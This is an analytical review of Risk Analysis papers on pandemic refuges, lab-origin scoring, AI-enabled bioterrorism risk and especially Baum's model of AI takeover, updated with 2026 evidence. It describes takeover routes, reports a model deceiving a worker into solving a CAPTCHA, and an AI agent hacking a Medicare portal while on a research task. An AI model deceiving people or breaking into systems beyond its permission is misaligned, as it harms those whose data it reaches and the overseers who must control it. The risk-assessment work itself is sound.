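Brown and Cox prefer making infrastructure resilient to many kinds of attack to trying to predict which one will occur. Refuges apply the same idea to human survival, since a well-isolated population might escape a pandemic whether it began in an animal, a laboratory or a terrorist plot. Matheny discussed bioterrorism and refuges in 2007, and two New Zealand researchers, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, later asked which places would make suitable refuges.

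Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, compared 20 sovereign island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders. They described each in nine domains covering its location, population, resources and society. Australia ranked first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. They presented the ranking as an illustration and said further work should refine the measures and their weights. They left largely unexplored how quickly each country could close its borders, and whether a smaller island such as Tasmania might be a better refuge than a whole country.

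In *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, Boyd and Wilson (2021) used data from the first nine months of the COVID-19 pandemic as some evidence on borders and widened the comparison to 14 indices. The order stayed the same, with Australia scoring 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58.

Composite scores of this kind can rate a refuge highly even if it could fail for lack of one necessity, and better weights cannot fully fix this. If an analyst simply averaged 14 indices, an island with 0.9 on 13 of them and zero on food would score 0.84, higher than Australia.

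In late 2022, the journal published Boyd and Wilson's study of nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that might follow a nuclear war if soot from burning cities blocked the sunlight. A very large volcanic eruption could have a similar effect. Boyd and Wilson first asked which islands could still feed themselves in a severe case, then compared those islands on wider measures of resilience. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu looked the most resilient.

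Boyd and Wilson then examined New Zealand in detail, and the results were less encouraging. The country exports a lot of food but depends on trade for other essentials, including some components that its industries need and it cannot make. Its energy supply is precarious in places, and its only oil refinery closed in 2022. Its farms could grow enough food but might not be able to harvest it or get it to the cities. Boyd and Wilson warn that society could break down rapidly without better preparation. Many of the measures they propose would also be useful in lesser emergencies.

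Seth Baum and the geographer Vanessa Adams questioned whether a refuge has to be an island. They studied China and Western Australia, which both have land borders but kept COVID-19 infections low for the first two years. The society's summary, *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022), gives China an estimated 1,358 cases per 100,000 people between March 2020 and January 2022, compared with 98,556 in the United States and 142,365 in India. India's estimate evidently includes repeat infections. Western Australia's figure was 48.8, but it counts only official cases and would be higher if it included undetected ones.

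These cases show that a determined government can keep a virus out for a long time even if its territory is not an island. They are weaker evidence about a pandemic that threatens human survival. Western Australia reopened in March 2022, after most of its people had been vaccinated, and the virus then spread widely. A refuge from a much deadlier disease might have to stay closed for many years, with no outside supplies and no vaccine expected.

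### Scoring the origin of SARS-CoV-2

In 2024 the journal published a paper by Chen, Kalyar, Chughtai and MacIntyre assessing whether SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, had a natural origin. They used a modified version of the Grunow-Finke tool, a scoring system for distinguishing natural epidemics from unnatural ones. The original version was meant to detect biological attacks. According to *Mathematical models and analysis tools for risk assessment of unnatural epidemics*, its inputs include the political and military situation in the affected area, the traits of the pathogen and the course of the epidemic.

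The modified tool has 11 criteria, among them unusual strains, geographic distribution and mode of transmission. Two researchers scored them independently from published sources, according to BBC Science Focus's *COVID-19 more likely originated from a lab than animals*. Their scores agreed completely and totalled 41 out of 60 (68%), which the tool classes as more likely unnatural than natural. Chen and colleagues say the result cannot prove where the virus came from, but shows that a laboratory origin "cannot be easily dismissed".

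The 68% is a share of the available points, not the probability that the virus came from a laboratory. Converting it to a probability would require knowing how often natural and unnatural epidemics score that high, and very few unnatural epidemics have been confirmed. Agreement between scorers does not show that the tool is accurate either, since two people can apply the same flawed criteria in the same way.

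The choice of criteria matters because a feature can look suspicious and still be weak evidence of an epidemic's origin. Suppose that 90% of epidemics from laboratories involve an unusual strain, and so do 60% of natural epidemics of new diseases. By Bayes' theorem, finding such a strain multiplies the odds of a laboratory origin by only 1.5. If the odds had been ten to one in favour of a natural origin, they would still be almost seven to one. A points system leaves out those starting odds. It may also count the same evidence twice if two criteria, such as rapid spread and unusual intensity, tend to occur together. Rapid spread is also weak evidence of a laboratory origin, because any virus that causes a pandemic must spread well.

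SpillOver, a similar tool, ranks animal viruses by their risk of infecting people and spreading. *Focusing a viral risk ranking tool on prediction* points out that some of the tool's criteria are known only after a virus has reached humans, so a test against past outbreaks is partly circular. Removing those criteria replaced eight of the top ten viruses with ones not yet known to have infected people.

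*Analysis of COVID-19 outbreak origin in China in 2019* (Radosavljevic, 2021) had earlier used a different scoring method and reached a result closer to that of Chen and colleagues. It called the natural explanation questionable and an accidental introduction possible, but found no conclusive evidence about the virus's source. This gives Chen and colleagues' result only limited support, because both methods treat unusual features as signs of an unnatural origin. Other scientists, working from the early cases and genetic samples, think the evidence points to the wildlife trade at a market in Wuhan. A score like 41 out of 60 can justify a closer investigation, but it cannot settle a dispute about case and genetic evidence.

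### AI and deliberate biological threats

In 2023 a US executive order, since revoked, called for an assessment of how AI could increase biological risk. In *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, Walsh (2024) considered how to carry out such an assessment. The February 2024 draft offered a single framework, which Walsh called "simplistic", and discussed its shortcomings. The version in the journal's December 2025 issue has a quantitative and a qualitative framework, and applies both to hypothetical scenarios.

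The scenarios are invented, so they can show how each framework turns assumptions into a judgement, but not how much AI has increased the danger. Walsh discusses the limitations of both approaches and concludes that assessment methods must keep pace with AI's progress in the life sciences.

AI's effect on the risk of a biological attack is hard to estimate because it depends on how many people would attempt one and how likely each is to succeed, and a test of what an AI model knows about biology doesn't directly measure either. Suppose ten people would attempt an attack over some period, each with a 1% chance of success, so that the expected number of successes is 0.1. If AI doubles each person's chance, the expected number rises to 0.2. But easier attacks may also tempt more people to try. Ten newcomers with the same 2% chance would raise the total to 0.4, while ten less capable ones with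 a 0.5% chance would raise it only to 0.25.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the non-profit research organisation GovAI, proposes a framework for converting companies' test results into estimates of risk. It notes that experts disagree about how seriously to take the threat, especially from people acting alone. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in the RAND Corporation paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. They want new tests based on the separate tasks such a project involves. Their examples concern the guidance a model can give, but an estimate of risk also requires the chance that someone could follow it successfully.

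By 2026 there was still no agreed way to estimate these numbers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks*, Mount (2026) reports on a June 2025 meeting held by two US non-profits, the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute. Participants from universities, industry and government identified bottlenecks in how analysts recognise and understand combined threats from AI and biology, particularly deliberate misuse.

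In Brown and Cox's example from the earlier dispute about terrorism, research raised the attacker's chance of success from 60% to 72% by helping the attacker choose between two attacks, without making either more effective. An AI system could increase the risk in the same way by giving would-be attackers better advice about which plans would fail. A framework that held their choice of attack fixed would leave out this increase.

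## AI takeover and the special issue on AI, 2023 to 2026

### What the special issue covers

In the biological scenarios Walsh wrote for *Risk Analysis*, AI helps a human attacker. Only one paper in the first part of the journal's special issue on AI examines the possibility that an AI system might cause a catastrophe without an attacker.

The call for the special issue went out in June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. Yoo posted it on a forum for operations researchers, with a deadline of 15 December (Yoo, 2023, *Call for Papers*). It invited work on using AI to aid risk analysis and on the risks AI brings "to our lives, companies, and institutions". The issue's editors were Vicki Bier, Emanuele Borgonovo, Cynthia Rudin and the journal's editor-in-chief, Tony Cox.

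The first part came out in April 2025 with 14 papers. *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI*, by Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues, summarises each of them. Seven develop or assess tools for risk analysts. Madsen, Dillon and Morris, for example, used US Coast Guard records of near misses to predict accidents at sea. Collier, Gruss and Abrahams asked ChatGPT and other models, now several generations old, how products might fail, and showed the answers to safety experts, who found them inconsistent, generic and sometimes unrealistic.

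The other seven papers are about risks from AI, mostly small-scale ones. One team studied ten robots that store coats and bags in a public cloakroom and might collide with each other or mishandle someone's belongings. Another paper, based on 40 interviews, is about safety in medical AI. Osman and El-Gendy's economic model of how AI-driven cyberattacks could disrupt world trade comes closer to covering a large disaster. Seth Baum's paper is the only one on AI takeover. The editors mention that it addresses whether LLMs need more aggressive governance, but they don't give its answer.

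Bier and colleagues introduced the second part in March 2026. The Society for Risk Analysis's contents list for that month has three papers centred on AI, none of them about catastrophe. One found that patients' main worries about medical AI were poor data and loss of privacy, one uses an LLM to extract causes and effects from reports of failures at nuclear plants, and one maps possible attacks on AI systems that trade carbon credits. The Society for Risk Analysis (2026) has also called for papers for another special issue, on teams of humans and AI, due in summer 2027.

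These counts don't show how likely researchers think a takeover is, because researchers write about what they can study. A coast guard has thousands of incident reports, but nobody has records of AI takeovers. People who work on catastrophic AI risk also have other places to publish.

### Risk attitudes in algorithms

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's contribution, which Risk Analysis had already printed in its October 2024 issue, is about a problem that arises even when an AI system has accurate information. Any algorithm that recommends a decision under uncertainty contains an attitude to risk, whether or not its designers thought about one. That attitude depends on the analysts, their employer, the experts who advise them and the process of choosing which options to consider. It may differ from the attitude of the people who use the algorithm or are affected by its decisions.

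One of Paté-Cornell's two examples is a doctor using AI to choose a patient's treatment. Suppose treatment A gives the patient ten more years for certain, while treatment B gives 22 years or one year with equal probability. B's average is higher, at 11.5 years, so an algorithm that maximises expected years of life recommends B. But a patient who badly wants to see a child grow up might think B no better than eight certain years, and would choose A. The algorithm has made no factual mistake, but maximising the average reflects a risk-neutral attitude that this patient doesn't share.

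The other example is a skipper in a sailing race who receives AI-processed information about conditions on different courses. A skipper far behind may reasonably take a gamble that the leader would refuse, so no single risk attitude suits both. Paté-Cornell recommends making the AI's built-in risk attitude visible and letting users adjust it.

That remedy works best when one person bears the consequences. If an algorithm helps run a power grid or a weapons system, the consequences fall on millions of people, who will not agree on a setting.

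### Baum's model of AI takeover

*Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) defines an AI takeover catastrophe as an event in which AI systems gain control of the world, so that humans can no longer shut them down, and use that control in a way that causes catastrophe, perhaps by killing everyone. Baum could compare theory about AI takeover with LLMs that millions of people were already using, whereas earlier analysts had to imagine the AI systems.

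The theory describes two main routes to takeover. In the rapid one, a single system makes itself much more capable, for instance by rewriting its own code, and overpowers everyone who tries to stop it. In Baum's LLM example, a model trained to choose the best next piece of text turns the world's resources into a giant factory for doing so. In the gradual one, firms hand more and more of the economy to AI until they cannot remove it without widespread failures, and people then lose oversight of it. Baum calls both scenarios illustrations and admits that they may seem fanciful.

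The gradual route to AI takeover begins with familiar behaviour. The society's website says the journal will publish a study of "agentic loafing", in which clinicians stop using AI as a tool and simply approve its judgements.

Baum lists seven characteristics that AI systems might need for a takeover catastrophe. The first six come from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the seventh covers what the systems would do with their abilities.

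| Characteristic | Meaning | Baum's evidence on LLMs in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| C1: Intelligence amplification | Increasing their own cognitive abilities | Some self-improvement in narrow fields |
| C2: Strategizing | Planning for distant goals against intelligent opponents | Failure at simple planning tasks |
| C3: Social manipulation | Getting people to help, knowingly or not | Some successful deception |
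| C4: Hacking | Exploiting security flaws despite human opposition | Useful tools for human hackers |
| C5: Technology research | Inventing technologies to overcome humans | Useful but unreliable tools for scientists |
| C6: Economic productivity | Earning resources, or making human labour unnecessary | Gains for some workers, losses for developers |
| C7: Dangerous goals | Pursuing goals that would lead to takeover and catastrophe | Unclear |

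The risk is then the product of two probabilities:

R = P_T(C1, …, C6) × P_K(C7)

P_T is the probability that the systems are able to take over, and P_K is the probability that a takeover catastrophe happens if they are. A system with a one-in-100 chance of being able to take over, and a one-in-ten chance of causing catastrophe if it could, would pose a risk of one in 1,000.

Baum puts no numbers into the equation. The list may be incomplete, some items may be unnecessary, and nobody knows how the six capabilities combine. They also depend on each other, since a system that can manipulate people can trick someone into revealing a password. If takeover required all six and a future system had an even chance of each, P_T would be one in 64 if the capabilities were independent, but one in two if they all came from the same general ability, so that a system had either all of them or none. An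 analyst who knew the probability of each capability but not how they depend on each other could therefore be wrong about P_T by a factor of 32.

There were also practical obstacles, because developers kept some facts about their models secret and even they did not fully understand how the models worked. Baum also deliberately limited the detail, because a precise account of what takeover requires might help someone build a system capable of it.

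### The evidence in 2024

Planning was the clearest weakness. Bubeck and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for sentences that still made sense with the words in reverse order, such as "Alice likes Bob". One of its attempts was "We need both to survive", which makes no sense when reversed ("Survive to both need we"). Baum considers strategizing arguably the most important capability for takeover and finds it difficult to imagine a takeover without it.

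Models could improve themselves in a limited sense. Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai had used models to write a million programming problems with solutions, and training models on these made them better at programming. But people were still driving progress at the frontier, with huge investments in computing power and better hardware and software.

Baum's main point about hacking and technology research was that humans directed the work. Models helped people find security flaws or study molecules, but takeover would require a system to do such work by itself and for its own ends. Scientific models were also unreliable. Meta withdrew one, Galactica, after three days because it produced false science.

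Social manipulation and economic productivity looked more advanced. In one well-known test, a model posed as a person with poor eyesight to persuade a worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it. Models also raised output, especially among less skilled workers. However, they often made things up, and their developers were losing money. In its summary, *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum's institute, GCRI, says that LLMs fell particularly short on C1, C2, C4 and C5.

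The evidence on goals was harder to interpret. A model trained to predict text might seek more resources for doing so, or it might not represent a world outside the text at all. A model of the second kind would probably be incapable of takeover, and P_K applies only to systems that are capable of it. The harmless behaviour of weaker systems may therefore provide little evidence about P_K.

Baum concluded that P_T was low, perhaps very low, for the models of 2024, but not zero, since they might have undiscovered abilities or be hiding some. P_T was more uncertain for future models. Baum suspected that deep learning, the technique behind LLMs, had fundamental limits, but accepted that well-informed people disagreed and that existing models had already surprised their makers. A larger system that combined LLMs with other kinds of AI might also make up for the LLMs' weaknesses.

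### Warning signs instead of a moratorium

In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a worldwide moratorium on new LLMs, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on rogue data centres. Baum objected that the leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, so enforcing the ban could increase the risk of a different global catastrophe. Baum also thought such an extreme measure might not be justified, because the models of 2024 seemed far from being able to take over and the next ones would probably be similar.

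Baum preferred to monitor the listed capabilities and to act more forcefully if they increased significantly, for instance by halting research until developers had dealt with the danger. Monitoring is a small burden compared with a moratorium, and very valuable if it changes what governments do. But governments would have to act before a takeover, because they might not be able to afterwards.

Baum is sceptical of instead asking experts for the probability of takeover, because nobody has expert-level understanding of some subjects, and the future capabilities of LLMs may be one of them. Other researchers have continued to consult experts on AI risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study, in which participants usually answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds.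 A panel of that size limits the influence of any one person's opinion, which Baum also wanted, but it can't provide knowledge that none of its members has.

### The warning signs in 2026

Baum wrote that it would be much more concerning if existing LLMs were doing most of the work in frontier LLM research. The best public evidence on this is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

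That does not mean AI was responsible for 80% of the progress. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI's help accounts for 0.8 of the 2, or 40%. METR's estimates of the new pace range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and the same calculation gives shares from 7% to 52%. These shares leave out any help AI gave in the earlier period. Lorica adds that the estimated pace falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, and that the results may not apply to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Baum's first warning sign has clearly grown stronger, but these figures don't establish that AI is doing most of the research.

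The evidence on hacking is more concrete. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Officials said the agent was working on a health research task at the time, Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports.

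Baum's concern was hacking by an AI system in pursuit of its own goals, such as escaping human control. By that standard the breach meets only half the test, because the agent hacked without being a human hacker's tool, but apparently in the service of an assigned task. I'd say — 

though Baum might not — that the other half offers little comfort. Baum's own definition of dangerous goals includes catastrophe as a by-product of some harmless aim, and an agent that breaks into a government system to finish its research is a small example of the same pattern. Still, a single breach of a statistics portal is a long way from the skill that a takeover would need.

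Other evidence suggests that the risk is low, at least for now. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, as the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains. In October METR published a review of the misalignment section. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or the models' training. In Baum's terms, METR was relying on a low P_T, because nobody had shown that P_K was low.

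This kind of reassurance weakens as models improve. Suppose nobody can rule out a P_K of one in two. With a P_T of one in 10,000, the risk could be as high as one in 20,000. If P_T rises to one in 100, the risk could be as high as one in 200, even though the models' goals are no worse. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

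Several of Baum's premises are now out of date. If METR's central estimate is right, AI contributes substantially to AI research at one leading company, and hacking no longer requires a human hacker. GPT-4's trouble with reversible sentences is weak evidence of what agents can do now that they can get into a government portal on their own. Baum also thought that shortages of training data or money might slow progress, and cited a projection that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2026. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

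The method has held up better than the evidence. Analysts could have used it in 2024 to decide which warning signs to look for, and two of those signs have since appeared. Its main weakness is that Baum never defined a "significant" change, so two people can accept all the evidence from 2026 and still disagree about whether it is time to halt research. Faster progress makes this more serious, because a warning sign that would have given governments four years to prepare would give them only two if the pace doubled. Monitoring also depends on companies' cooperation, as Anthropic's redactions show.

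### Critics of existential risk research

Some critics think that discussing existential risk from AI draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue this in *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024, found 233 entries, and removed duplicates and papers that did not focus on the subject.

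Bareis and colleagues found that many authors define dangerous AI by comparing it with humans, or assume that it will become conscious, without explaining how. Estimates of probabilities and dates were very common. Turchin, for example, gave a 5% chance of human-level AI within a few years, and Dung argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers make speculation seem precise and authors seem like "experts". Almost none of the papers considered the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI depends on.

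Much of this criticism seems fair, and Baum would agree with some of it. Baum's paper avoids the term "superintelligence" in its analysis, does not rely on machine consciousness and gives no probability of takeover. It also discusses constraints such as training data, the cost of computing and the concentration of chip manufacturing in Taiwan. This discussion is among the parts of the paper that have aged worst, because the constraints have not yet slowed progress as much as Baum thought they might, though they still could.

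Bareis and colleagues also say that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, only judge how plausible they are. That is true of takeover itself, but the steps towards it can be tested to some extent. One of the few sceptical papers they praise, by the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that falling research productivity and physical limits will prevent runaway growth in AI's abilities. METR's measurements so far count against that argument, but only at one company and on well-defined tasks.

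As for distraction, Baum accepts that LLMs cause other harms, including biased text, misinformation and the exploitation of low-paid workers, but argues that they don't justify ignoring takeover. If a careful analysis found the risk negligible, it would give people a better reason to concentrate on the other problems. The philosopher Huw Price argues more generally, in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This argument justifies investigating takeover, but it doesn't settle how much money or political attention the subject deserves.

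Bareis and colleagues are most persuasive when they ask researchers to study the institutions around AI as well as its capabilities. The Medicare breach happened in June, and the Australian government revealed it in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra. Baum's seven characteristics all describe AI systems, so an analyst who tracked only those would have recorded the hacking but missed the slow response.
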